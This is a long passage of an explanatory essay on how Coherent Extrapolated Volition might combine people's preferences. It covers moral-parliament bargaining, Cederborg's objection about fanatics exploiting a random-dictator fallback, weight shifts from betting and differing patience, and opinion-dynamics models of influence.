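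If every delegate backed their first choice, the pie could win with 40 votes out of 100. But under a lottery it would have only a 40 per cent chance of winning, so its supporters would have a reason to compromise too. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably settle on lentil curry, which is hardly anyone's favourite but which nobody strongly opposes.

The parliament differs from a "random dictator", where one voter drawn by lot gets exactly what they want, because delegates can first promise their votes to a compromise. The random dictator is still the fallback, since a group that refuses every deal can vote for its own favourite, which then has a chance of winning proportional to the group's size.

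In the CEV version, every person has a delegate with equal voting power. According to Arbital, this should protect animals even if most people don't care about them. Few people would gain much from cruelty once they had a superintelligence, so a small number of determined vegans could spend their influence on stopping it.

A parliament that decides one question at a time can cycle through the options without settling on one, as Ana, Ben and Chloe did over the valley. Newberry and Ord note that deciding everything in a single vote avoids this, though such a vote would be far too complicated for a person, but perhaps not for a superintelligence.

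The pretended lottery is harder to carry over to CEV. Bostrom could stipulate that imaginary delegates of moral theories don't know how the vote works. But CEV is supposed to give members everything the AI knows, so it would have to withhold from their delegates how the vote works.

### When wanting to do harm brings power

The lottery protects every minority, including people who want others to suffer, as Thomas Cederborg pointed out in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023). He imagined a tiny number of fanatics who believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment an AI could devise. They hold this belief sincerely and aren't bluffing to get a better deal.

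Their delegates and everyone else's believe that a few votes for the maximum punishment would give it a small chance of happening. Everyone else's delegates would accept almost anything to remove that chance, so they agree to vote for a lesser punishment. That punishment could still be horrific, because the AI can always think of something far worse to compare it with.

The maximum punishment could never have won, since the parliament takes the most popular option and only the fanatics wanted it. The other delegates would be accepting the lesser punishment to avoid a lottery that was never going to take place. But the lesser punishment now has nearly everyone's vote, so the AI carries it out.

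Yudkowsky gives a version with numbers. Suppose 1 per cent of people would like to create Hell for everyone but themselves, and that Hell is 100 times as bad for the others as a good future is good. Call the good future 1 and getting nothing 0. With a random dictator, the other 99 per cent can expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is worse than nothing, so they would give up the entire future in return for being left unharmed.

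The same thing can happen in a small group. One reviewer of Cederborg's post gave the example of five people, one of them a sadist, deciding about cake and spanking. If a spanking is five times as bad as cake is good, the other four can each expect 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2 from the draw, so they would give up all the cake to avoid it.

These figures are the most that the majority would be willing to give up. It might give up less, depending on how the two sides split the gains from agreeing. Suppose the 1 per cent think that having all the resources for some harmless purpose would be half as good as creating Hell, and the AI uses the Nash rule with each side weighted by its size. The 1 per cent would then get about 3 per cent of the resources. If Hell was 1,000 times as bad as a good future is good, they would get 12 per cent. If it was 10,000 times as bad, they would get everything.

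Like the utility monster, these people get their power from what they want, not from any ability. A brilliant member who wished everyone well would get no such advantage. Making everyone equally capable would therefore not prevent this kind of domination. Extrapolation would help only if it removed the wish to do harm, but Cederborg's fanatics regard punishing heretics as a duty, not as a hatred they would disown on reflection.

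In 2023, Yudkowsky added a note to the Arbital page accepting the objection as "more-than-sufficient reason" not to use a random dictator as the starting point for negotiation. His concession covers only the random-dictator fallback, not CEV as a whole. He wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV, and that it probably wasn't something for unenhanced humans to try anyway.

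Cederborg (2024) emphasises in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis* that the flaw went unnoticed for years. He thinks this is because the parliament was originally designed for one person weighing different moral theories. One person is unlikely to take seriously two theories whose delegates would want to torture each other, but some people do believe that others deserve eternal torment.

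### Changing the fallback

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg argues that the obvious repairs bring back other problems. The simplest repair, removing the lottery, would end the fanatics' advantage, but a united 51 per cent could then do whatever it liked to the other 49 per cent, even if it hardly cared about the result. In ordinary politics, a majority that tried this might face a civil war, but having a superintelligence on its side would remove that risk.

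Another repair would keep the lottery but let delegates vote only for actions that leave nobody worse off than they are now. This would rule out torture, but Cederborg argues that it would also rule out everything else, because among billions of people any action, including doing nothing, will make things worse for someone. Two members of rival sects would be enough to block every action if each considered it intolerable for an AI to leave the other unpunished. Punishing either would harm that person, and sparing them would make things worse by the other's standards.

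Some other fallbacks would help the fanatics even more. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider one in which each side expects the worst available outcome by its own standards. This would be harmless for Ana and Ben, who would each expect nothing and so split the wealth equally. But if Hell were among the options, the 99 per cent's fallback would be certain Hell instead of a 1 per cent chance of it. Even if Hell were only 100 times as bad as a good future is good, the 1 per cent would get everything under the weighted Nash rule.

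If the fallback were the world without CEV, a fanatic could threaten only the harm he could actually do. This would be a great improvement, but it would also give powerful people their advantage back. Someone who was both cruel and powerful would do especially well.

The designers could also invent a fallback in which everyone gets an equal share of resources and may use it only in ways that harm nobody. This would prevent both powerful and cruel members from gaining an advantage in bargaining. But the designers would have to define harm before the members had any say, and many of the members' disagreements would be about what counts as harm.

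Returning from bargaining to a weighted sum has its own dangers, because variance normalisation favours people like Fred, who cared about only one outcome in 100. Cederborg's extreme example is Bob, who gives the top score to one outcome and the bottom score to all the others. After normalisation, the gap between Bob's favourite and every other outcome is roughly the square root of the number of outcomes. If everyone else thinks half the outcomes are good and half are bad, the gap between their good and bad outcomes is 2.

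Bob could therefore outvote eight billion people who all hated his favourite outcome if the AI was considering more than about 2.6 × 10²⁰ outcomes. There are far more possible designs for a successor AI than that, so Bob, too, would dominate even if he was no more capable than anyone else.

### A veto over preferences about oneself

Cederborg thinks these failures have a common cause. A "Group AI", his name for any AI that does what a group wants, takes its preferences about each person from billions of other people. Each person would therefore have almost no say in what the AI wanted for them, and if it wanted something bad for them, it would be clever enough to get around most safeguards.

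He argues that this fault is part of the idea of a Group AI. In his example, Dave likes to crack his knuckles, and everyone else would prefer him to be someone who doesn't. They all feel equally strongly, agree about everything else, and have no views about personal freedom. An AI that did what the group wanted would change Dave, but giving him a real say over preferences about himself would mean leaving him alone, so no AI could do both.

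The example is convincing, but it leaves out people's respect for one another's freedom. Real people often want others to be left alone, even when they dislike what those people do, and extrapolation might strengthen that wish. The 2004 coherence rules would also let strong objections block an action, although they might not save Dave if everyone else felt just as strongly. Cederborg has shown that doing what a group wants can't guarantee any one person's safety. He also believes it would usually turn out badly, which is less clear.

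Cederborg's remedy is to let each person veto some of the preferences that others have about them. The AI would count a preference about Steve only if it showed concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve approved of counting it. The AI would then ignore the fanatics' wish to punish him, so their delegates would have nothing to threaten him with. Everyone would have the same protection. Cederborg considers it necessary for safety, but not sufficient, that people have some influence of this kind over preferences about them.

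The veto would deal with the fanatics much better than changing the fallback would. But the AI would have to decide which preferences are about Steve and which of those show concern for him. An inquisitor might sincerely believe that torture would save Steve's soul, and the rule would have to exclude the inquisitor's idea of concern.

The veto could also protect violent people. If Fred is violent and Steve wants him restrained, that is a preference about Fred, and Fred would veto it. The AI would have to make an exception for self-defence, and people would disagree about what that covers. The veto also wouldn't automatically protect artificial minds created later, since they wouldn't be among the original members.

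### Trade between people with different values

Under a suitable fallback, bargaining can also help minorities who mean no harm. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, considers a larger group that wants a comfortable human civilisation and a smaller one that wants to create as much well-being as possible across the universe. The larger group could take the Milky Way and the smaller group every other galaxy that humans can reach. Both would get nearly everything they wanted, even if the smaller group were tiny.

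This kind of moral trade works best when people want different things, and badly when both sides always want more resources and would use them in incompatible ways. Two people who care about worship but follow different gods may find less to trade with each other than either would with an environmentalist. Moorhouse and MacAskill think superintelligent advisers could find many more deals than people do now, and make contracts that nobody could break.

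Unbreakable contracts might also make threats more believable. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she could commit to mistreating large numbers of them unless he gives her what he has. Unlike Cederborg's fanatics, she doesn't want to cause suffering. She only needs to be able and willing to hurt the animals. Capable members could therefore use threats to dominate if they were also ruthless.

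Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that people with good values would be less willing to make threats, and might lose most of their resources to people who do make them. If terrible things are much worse than good things are good, carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the future's value. They say they haven't looked deeply into the problem. There is little public work on it, partly because writing about threats might encourage people to make them.

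An AI running CEV could forbid members from making such threats while they bargain. Bostrom's delegates can't extort one another this way, because each acts on their theory's actual values. The rule would protect members only if the AI could tell a threat from a sincere preference, and it wouldn't help against the sincere fanatics.

### How many people need to hold power

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that concentrated power makes moral trade less useful, because a small group may not include anyone with the right values. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) estimates how many people would be enough to include someone who has them. It assumes that there is a correct moral view, that on this view twice the resources can do twice the good, and that any two people with power differ as much as two people picked at random.

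The main model has three kinds of people. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with flourishing beings, which the model treats as the correct goal. "Rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible. "Easygoers" care mostly about nearby galaxies and would give up the rest for little in return. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the future achieves B/(B + R) of its possible value.

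Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. A group of 100 people in power will probably include neither, and the expected value is about 1 per cent of the maximum. With 10,000 people it is about 43 per cent, and with 100,000 it is practically 50 per cent. Adding more people after that hardly changes the expected value.

The first few bodhisattvas matter so much because they can buy distant galaxies that almost nobody else wants. If they couldn't, a small group chosen at random would just be a bigger gamble, as likely to have too many bodhisattvas as too few.

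Larger groups can also pay for what Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* calls moral public goods, things that many people want to exist for moral reasons. Suppose each person values spending on such a good at a thousandth of spending on their private wishes. No one would pay for it alone. But if 1,000 people agree to contribute equally, the total spending is worth as much to each person as the money they gave up, so they break even. With more people, everyone gains. According to the article, the fraction could be as low as a millionth, in which case about a million people would need to take part.

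Adding people also increases the chance of including a "destroyer", someone who wants to ruin the future and could do it alone. If one person in a million is a destroyer, a group of a million has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. According to the article, it is fairly unlikely that anyone could do so much damage alone. CEV wouldn't let any member act alone either. But if a randomly chosen member decided the outcome when bargaining failed (a "random-dictator" fallback), every destroyer would have some chance of being chosen and could use that chance to bargain.

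Taking these effects together, the article estimates that the best number of people in power is between 10,000 and a million. Even a million is about one in 8,000 people now alive, so this could mean excluding nearly everyone. But the estimate leaves out fairness, and according to the article, the true best number is probably higher. The figures also depend heavily on guesses, including that somewhere between one in a million and one in four people are bodhisattvas.

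The assumption about random differences matters most for domination. People who seized power together would probably have similar backgrounds and values, so 10,000 of them might include no more variety than a few dozen people chosen at random. According to the article, this makes a coup by a small group much more worrying than a gradual rise in inequality. Its results support including many different kinds of people, but are much weaker evidence on whether each should have equal influence.

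The date of the bargain could also affect who gains from it. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that many people today could be mostly satisfied by comfort, security and other things they would soon have enough of. In a bargain struck now, they might happily give up distant galaxies in exchange for these things. Once they were rich and had all the comfort they could use, they might want the galaxies too. Someone who already cared about the distant future would therefore do better to bargain early.

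## How weights shift over long horizons

Even if a bargain starts by giving every member equal weight, a few members could end up with nearly all the weight through repeated trades, without persuading or threatening anyone. Members who expect different futures, or who care about the future to different degrees, can all expect to gain by giving up weight in some circumstances for more weight in others.

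### Betting on the colour of a cake

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch 2017) asks how a machine should act for two owners with different goals and beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell 2017) illustrates the answer with Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake between them. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

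If the robot splits the cake, each of them gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet, but a robot that gives their utilities fixed weights can't offer it. With equal weights it always splits the cake, because 20 + 20 is more than 30. If it gives one of them more than twice the other's weight, that person always gets the whole cake.

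The bet is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one owner without being worse for the other, when each judges by their own beliefs. Critch proves that such a policy always maximises a weighted sum of what the owners expect:

w₁ × (Alice's expected utility) + w₂ × (Bob's expected utility)

Alice's expected utility adds up her utility for each colour, multiplied by the probability she gives that colour. Once the cake turns out to be red, the robot can affect only the part of the sum about red cakes:

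w₁ × 0.9 × (Alice's utility) + w₂ × 0.1 × (Bob's utility)

A robot with two owners, Alice and Bob, updates their weights after each observation. It multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that the owner had given to what it observed. If their weights started equal and Alice gave the observation nine times the probability that Bob did, she now counts nine times as much as he does, so she gets the cake they both want. When the owners share beliefs, the robot multiplies both weights by the same number, so their relative weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities.

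The arithmetic is the same as for someone choosing between two theories, one in which Alice is right about both the world and what to value, and one in which Bob is. Critch calls this pairing of beliefs and values a fiction. Guessing the colour of a cake doesn't improve anyone's values, and Bob accepts the rule only because he expects to win.

The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights, and a policy that ignores Bob completely is also Pareto-optimal. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice thought Bob had seen something she hadn't, she would change her own view, or perhaps offer him some of her weight in return for the information.

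### From a small edge to nearly all the weight

Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights and, in every round, the machine observes whether some event happens. The true probability is 0.6. Ana believes it is 0.6, Ben believes it is 0.5, and neither ever changes their mind. Each time the event happens, the ratio of Ana's weight to Ben's grows by a factor of 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. Each time it doesn't, the ratio shrinks by a factor of 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The logarithm of the ratio therefore grows on average by

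0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

per round. Typically, Ana has about 7.5 times Ben's weight after 100 rounds and more than 20,000 times after 500. Luck matters at first, and Ben still has about an 18 per cent chance of being ahead after 100 rounds, but his chance falls to about 1 per cent after 500.

Ben agrees to this because he expects the opposite. If the true probability were 0.5, the ratio would move in his favour at almost exactly the same rate.

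Being in a large majority wouldn't protect Ben for long. If eight billion people believed 0.5 and one other person believed 0.6, that one person would typically hold half the total weight after about 1,130 rounds. The effective number of members would then be about four.

Learning from experience helps Ben much more. Suppose he starts with ten equally likely guesses about the probability, one of which is 0.6, and revises them correctly. He will always give the full sequence of results at least a tenth of the probability that Ana gives it, so she can never get more than ten times ahead. But if he starts by treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, her lead has no fixed limit. If the event happens in exactly 60 per cent of rounds, Ana would be about 18 times ahead after 500 rounds and about 800 times ahead after a million.

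### Market selection

Economists have studied the same process in financial markets. Paul Cootner argued in 1964 that traders who forecast better than average would accumulate wealth, so their forecasts would carry more and more weight. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, and Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, worked out conditions under which he was right. If people can trade on every possible event, total resources stay within fixed limits, everyone is equally patient, and some traders have correct beliefs, then only those traders keep their wealth in the long run. Traders' attitudes to risk do not affect who keeps their wealth.

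*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) explains why traders agree to this. Ben is certain that, over an unlimited future, the event will happen half the time, so he would sell everything he might own in futures where it happens 60 per cent of the time. Ana is certain that one of those futures will come about, so she buys it all. In the simplest model, described in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008), the ratio of two traders' wealth changes by exactly the same factors as Critch's weights. Every inaccurate trader eventually loses nearly everything, so inaccurate traders can't survive as a group by relying on a few lucky members.

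Traders can lose everything even if they learn well. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) proves that a trader survives only if their total shortfall in wealth growth, compared with every competitor, stays below some fixed limit. A shortfall that grows without limit, however slowly, drives them out. Traders who update their beliefs by the rules of probability do very well if the truth is among the possibilities they consider, but if they miss it even slightly, they lose to competitors who use cruder, more flexible methods.

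The conditions for market selection often fail. If people can't trade on every event, over-optimistic traders may push up the price of an asset so far that better-informed traders sensibly save less and spend more, and so lose their share of the wealth. In an economy that grows or shrinks fast enough, a trader's survival also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them.

Even when the market selects the most accurate person, its estimate may be worse than a simple average of people's beliefs. Suppose the true probability is 0.6, Ben believes 0.5 and Chloe believes 0.7. Their average is exactly right, but Ben is very slightly closer to the truth by the measure that determines long-run wealth, so he eventually holds all of it and the market's estimate settles at 0.5. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* criticizes the standard models for selecting the single most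 accurate person, which prevents opposite errors from cancelling out.

CEV has less to gain from this kind of selection than a market does. Moving wealth to good forecasters can make prices more accurate, but a superintelligence could forecast well without giving anyone extra say over its values.

### Weight for those who can wait

A person's annual discount factor is how much they value a benefit one year from now compared with the same benefit today. If Ana's factor is 0.99 and Ben's is 0.98, Ana values a benefit in 500 years at about 0.66 per cent of the same benefit now, and Ben at about 0.004 per cent.

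When a machine plans the future for both Ana, whose discount factor is 0.99, and Ben, whose discount factor is 0.98, it multiplies the utility each will get in a given year by their starting weight and by their discount factor raised to the number of years. The ratio of Ana's weight to Ben's therefore grows by a factor of 0.99/0.98 each year. If they start with equal weights, it reaches about 160 after 500 years. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (Alcalá, 2016) derives the same rule for people who share what they produce. Each year, a person's new share of the weight is their old share multiplied by their discount factor and divided by the group's weighted average discount factor. If Ana and Ben start with 50 per cent each, Ana has 50.25 per cent after one year.

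Ben has a good reason to accept this. Suppose a resource produces one unit a year forever, and each of them cares only about their own share and values a second unit as much as the first. Splitting it equally every year is worth 50 units today to Ana and 25 to Ben. If Ben takes everything for the first 50 years and Ana takes everything afterwards, it is worth about 60.5 to her and 31.8 to him. Both are more than a fifth better off, but Ben gets nothing after the fiftieth year.

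According to *Heterogeneous time preferences*, Frank Ramsey suggested in 1928, and Robert Becker showed in 1980, that over an unlimited future the most patient people end up owning all the capital while everyone else lives on wages. People who rely on wages could be worse off if a superintelligence had made their work worthless.

A small minority of patient people can gain most of the weight. If 1 per cent of humanity had Ana's discount factor and everyone else had Ben's, the patient 1 per cent would hold half the weight after about 450 years.

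Patience can also make up for bad predictions. In their 2008 survey, Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index, the logarithm of their discount factor minus a measure of how inaccurate their beliefs are. Anyone whose index is below the highest eventually loses nearly everything. For someone who believes a probability is 0.5 when it is really 0.6, that measure is 0.020, the same number that decided the contest between Ana and Ben.

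If Ben's beliefs are inaccurate and his discount factor is 0.99, while Ana's beliefs are accurate and hers is 0.98, Ana still comes to dominate over time. If her discount factor is 0.96, Ben dominates instead, even though his beliefs never become accurate.

### Unanimity, consistency and dictators

Ana and Ben could each take the whole resource for part of the time. But many results of CEV, such as a climate or a set of laws, would be shared by everyone, and these pose a further problem for a group whose members differ in patience.

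Suppose the group gives Ana and Ben equal weight and must choose between a shared harvest of 100 tonnes in 500 years and one of 101.3 tonnes a year later. Ana would wait, because she values the later harvest at 101.3 × 0.99, which is slightly more than 100. Ben wouldn't, because he values it at 101.3 × 0.98, which is less than 100. Today, the group plans to wait, since Ana puts about 160 times as much weight as Ben on anything so distant. But if the group gives them equal weight again after 500 years, the average discount factor will be 0.985. Since 101.3 × 0.985 is less than 100, the group will take the smaller harvest instead.

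Economists call such a group time-inconsistent, because the plan it thinks best at one date isn't the plan it thinks best later. The group is present-biased, meaning that it is patient about the distant future but impatient whenever a choice is close. Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, found a related pattern when members divide resources efficiently among themselves. Under common assumptions about the members' attitudes to risk, the group discounts the distant future at a lower rate than the near future, even if each member's rate never changes.

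Jackson and Yariv (2011) proved in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that if a group's members share the same consumption but differ at all in patience, every rule that respects unanimity and isn't a dictatorship is time-inconsistent, however it weights them. They point out in *Collective Time Preferences* that this is true even if everyone has the same tastes at any one moment. Voting leads to cycles, as it did with Ana, Ben and Chloe's valley.

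Jackson and Yariv also ran a laboratory experiment in which people acted as social planners. Three quarters of them made present-biased choices, and fewer than 2 per cent were time-consistent.

The dictator in these theorems could be any member, not just the most patient, because anyone's preferences would make the group consistent if they alone decided. Stéphane Zuber reached a similar conclusion in 2011 without mentioning a dictator. According to Alcalá, Zuber found that a group can respect unanimity and judge delays the same way at every date only if all its members have the same discount rate.

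The group can avoid the conflict by changing its weights over time. *Collective intertemporal choice* distinguishes time consistency from time invariance. Time invariance means that the group's preferences stay the same if the whole calendar moves forwards or backwards. A group without it can give Ana 160 times Ben's weight in year 500, as its original plan implied, and wait for the larger harvest. According to Alcalá, Antony Millner and Geoffrey Heal found in 2018 that a group can be consistent without a dictator if its weights change on the right schedule.

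The group has no dictator by the formal definition, because Ben's weight never reaches zero. But his influence on the distant future becomes negligible, so the group avoids having a dictator at the start by letting one member gradually gain almost all the influence.

Another way to avoid a dictatorship is to allow the group more complicated preferences. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) studies choices where people are unsure when a benefit will arrive. Suppose the group must respect unanimity and treat delays in the same way at every date. If it also has to judge these gambles by the standard formula, expected discounted utility, one member must be a dictator. With a wider class of preferences, the group can meet both conditions without necessarily having a dictator. It could then have preferences of a kind that none of its members has, which might be acceptable in an AI.

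### Whether this could happen in CEV

If the AI replaces everyone's beliefs with its own before it combines their wishes, nobody can gain weight by predicting well. All the members will assign the same probability to whatever happens next, so their weights will stay in the same proportions even if the AI is wrong. Nobody will need to trade weight for information either, because the AI will give everyone that information.

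The order of these steps matters because if the members bargained with their present beliefs and only then learned what the AI knew, its knowledge would settle a huge number of bets at once. In an example from Critch, Alice is 90 per cent sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80 per cent sure that they won't. If they don't appear, the machine multiplies her weight by 0.1 and his by 0.8, so his weight relative to hers grows eightfold. If she had been completely certain, she would have no weight left. Followers of a religion that made definite but mistaken predictions could lose nearly all their influence under a bargain they had agreed to.

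"Knew more" could also mean that the AI gives members its evidence and lets them draw their own conclusions. Members who started with different assumptions might still disagree. On questions with plenty of evidence, such as how often it rains, they should soon agree, and their weights should shift only a little. They might disagree for much longer about whether humanity will ever meet another civilisation, and their weights could shift a great deal once they found out. A disagreement that no observation could settle, perhaps about whether a copied mind feels anything, wouldn't affect their weights at all, because nobody could win the bet.

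Shared knowledge does less to stop patient members from gaining weight in the combined preferences. Some people are impatient because they doubt that a promised benefit will ever arrive, and sharing the AI's beliefs would remove that difference. Others wish they were better at waiting, so their extrapolated selves would probably be more patient. But someone could know everything the AI knows, have perfect self-control, and still care more about the next century than about the next million years.

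Extrapolation would also have to make people almost equally patient. If Ana's discount factor were 0.990 and Ben's were 0.989, she would have about 1.7 times his weight after 500 years and about 156 times his weight after 5,000.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) proves a similar impossibility for machines that combine several objectives. It considers whether everyone could use an "objective" time preference, just as Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. This would solve the problem, but only by replacing people's actual time preferences with an ideal one. CEV already does that to some extent, but if programmers chose everyone's discount factor, they would be making one of the most important value judgements in the procedure, a kind of decision Yudkowsky wanted to leave to humanity.

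The coherence rules wouldn't stop patient members from gaining weight, because every member would want the trade. Running CEV only briefly before replacing it wouldn't help much either. Members could use that time to agree on a constitution for the whole future, and Ben would be just as willing to give up his share of the distant part.

### What fixing the weights would cost

The programmers could have the AI give every member equal weight at every date, and forbid members from trading weight between dates or making it depend on what the AI observes. No one could then gain weight by predicting better or being more patient than others. But the members would lose some agreements they all wanted.

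Giving up such bets wouldn't be a great sacrifice. Alice and Bob each expect 27 from betting on the cake and only 20 from splitting it. But whatever colour the cake is, the bet gives one of them 30 and the other nothing, while splitting the cake gives them a total of 40. They both expect to gain from the bet only because at least one of them is mistaken. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, use a similar concern about differing beliefs to argue for restricting some financial trades.

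The lost trades over time are a more serious problem, because Ana and Ben can both gain from them without either being mistaken. In the yearly resource example, equal shares would make Ana lose about 10.5 units in today's terms and Ben about 6.8. An impatient member might reasonably ask why the AI should insist on keeping a share for him in a future he hardly cares about.

Fixed weights could also make a shared AI less attractive. Critch worries that if countries can't reach a good enough agreement, they will build separate AIs and race one another, leaving less time to make them safe. Letting members make trades that benefit everyone would give them another reason to cooperate.

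If the AI reset everyone's weights to equal each year for the whole remaining future, it would keep changing its plans, as the group did with the harvest. It could avoid this by committing to a plan in advance, but it would then have to decide how much weight to give Ana's greater concern for the distant future.

A guaranteed minimum would be a reasonable compromise. Suppose Ana and Ben can trade, but each must receive at least a quarter of the resource every year. Ben could take three quarters for the first 50 years and a quarter afterwards. Each would get half of what they would gain from unrestricted trade, and the effective number of members would never fall below 1.6.

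The same guarantee would be harder to give eight billion people. If each person had to keep at least half of an equal share, a small patient group could still acquire the other half from everyone else through trade, and might eventually hold slightly more than half of the total. A higher minimum would leave that group with less, but it would prevent more trades that impatient people wanted to make.

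## How discussion can concentrate influence

A guaranteed minimum would protect a member's weight when the AI combines everyone's views, but it wouldn't stop other members from shaping that member's views beforehand. CEV extrapolates people as if they "had grown up farther together", so each person's volition depends partly on the people around them. Yudkowsky thought that nobody could predict social interaction exactly, but that it was no harder to predict than one person's volition.

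Yudkowsky doesn't specify how the extrapolated people would change one another's minds. Sociologists, economists and mathematicians have built simple models of this process. Depending on the model, someone who starts with slightly more of other people's attention might end up with nearly all the influence, keep a slight lead, or lose it.

### Averaging other people's views

In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot modeled a group that discusses a question in rounds. In each round, everyone replaces their view with a weighted average of the group's views, including their own, with weights that stay the same from round to round.

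Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe discuss how much of the forest to leave wild, starting from 40, 50 and 60. Each row shows the weight one of them gives to each person's view.

| | Ana's view | Ben's view | Chloe's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Chloe | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

After one round they are at 43, 48 and 53, and after two rounds at 44.5, 47 and 49.5. The gaps halve every round as all three converge on 46.

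To find Ana's influence, take everyone who listens to her, multiply each listener's own influence by the weight they give her, and add up the results. She counts as one of her own listeners. If her share is a, Ben and Chloe together have 1 − a, so

a = 0.8a + 0.3(1 − a)

and a is 0.6. Ben and Chloe have 0.2 each. These shares are the long-run weights of the table, because after many rounds everyone's view is 0.6 of Ana's starting view plus 0.2 of each of the others'. The effective number of members is about 2.3.

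All three vote for 46 at the end, so the result is the same whether their votes count equally or Ana's counts for less. No weighting of their final views can recover what Ben and Chloe originally wanted.

Ana has this much influence partly because the others respect her and partly because she gives their views little weight. Suppose Ben and Chloe respected her no more than each other, and each gave a weight of 0.6 to their own view and 0.2 to each of the other two views. If Ana still gave 0.8 to her own view, she would have half of the total influence.

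### When a large group finds the truth

In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2007) asked when such a group would reach the right answer. They assumed that a right answer exists and that each person starts with it plus an independent error. They proved that a growing group converges on the truth if and only if the largest individual influence shrinks towards zero. Otherwise, one person's error continues to affect the group's answer, however large the group becomes.

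The condition is easiest to check when attention is mutual and everyone listens equally to all their contacts, because each person's influence is then proportional to how many contacts they have. Suppose eight billion people each have 100 contacts, made up of 99 ordinary people and Ana, who listens to all eight billion in return. Each person gives Ana only a hundredth of their attention, but she has about 1 per cent of all the influence, or 79 million times an equal share. The effective number of members is about 10,200.

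According to *Granular DeGroot Dynamics* (2021), if nobody has more than some fixed number of contacts, the most influential member's influence must shrink toward zero as the group grows. When attention isn't mutual, a small group can lead everyone to a wrong conclusion if each outsider gives it at least some fixed share of attention, directly or through others.

Golub and Jackson call a society that finds the truth "wise", but a wise society needn't be fair. A small minority of a vast population could hold most of the influence, and the society could still count as wise if each member's share were tiny. There may also be no true value for how much forest people should want, in which case their opinions have no errors to cancel out.

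People in DeGroot's model also treat repeated information as new evidence, a mistake that extrapolation might correct. If Ben hears Ana's view from her and again from Chloe, who got it from Ana, he counts it twice. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call this persuasion bias and show that it makes a person's influence depend on their connections as well as their accuracy. Someone who "thought faster" would ask where Chloe got her information, which should remove much of Ana's extra influence on questions of fact. The effect on values is less clear, because Ben might want to share his friends' outlook, in which case he isn't miscounting anything.

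Many people will have no starting view on an obscure question, such as the order in which an AI should evaluate people's desires. *Naïve Learning with Uninformed Agents* extends DeGroot's model to such cases. A person's influence is then roughly proportional to the share of uninformed people who first hear about the question through them, and well-connected uninformed people count for more. If 100 equally well-connected people have no view, and 90 first hear about the question through Ana and 10 through Ben, Ana gets about 90 per cent of the influence. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) finds a related advantage for people who act early, because many of those who act later observe them.

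The AI could remove Ana's advantage by explaining every question to everyone itself. But then everyone would first hear about each question from the AI, and its choice of explanation could matter more than anything Ana did.

### Holding on to a starting view

DeGroot's people give up their starting views surprisingly easily. As *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) recounts, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen introduced a version in the 1990s in which people stay attached to them. In each round, a person's new view is

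λ × (weighted average of the group's views) + (1 − λ) × (their starting view)

where λ is how open they are to others, from 0 to 1. At 1 this is DeGroot's model, and at 0 nobody can move them.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe use the same table of weights, and λ is 0.5 for all three. They settle at about 42, 48.7 and 55.3, with an average of 48.7. Ana now has 42 per cent of the influence on that average, and Ben and Chloe have 29 per cent each. The effective number of members rises to 2.9.

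Attachment also lets the AI correct for influence gained through discussion. If it gave Ana's final view a weight of 0.2 and the others' 0.4 each, the result would be 50, and all three starting views would influence it equally. Ana might object that her final view counts half as much as Ben's, but the lower weight would only remove the extra influence she gained by talking to him.

The drawback is lasting disagreement. *Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents* (2016) attributes such disagreement more to people's attachment to their own opinions than to a lack of contact between them, and notes that this fits the evidence on why real groups fail to agree. CEV would be less likely to act on a question if people still disagreed this much about it.

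Attachment to starting views spreads influence only if people are attached to a similar degree. Suppose Ben and Chloe are completely open, with a λ of 1, while Ana's is 0.99. In each round, Ana moves 1 per cent of the way back to her starting view, and the others don't move back at all. All three eventually reach 40, where Ana started, and they are practically there after 1,000 rounds. Ana's slight stubbornness makes her a dictator because the others have none. *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020), a survey of the field, puts the general point as "stubbornness translates into social power".

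Discussion poses a problem for coherent extrapolated volition because the procedure extrapolates people towards who they wish they were, and many people wish they were more open-minded. If the AI granted that wish, they could lose influence to people who had never wished to be more open-minded.

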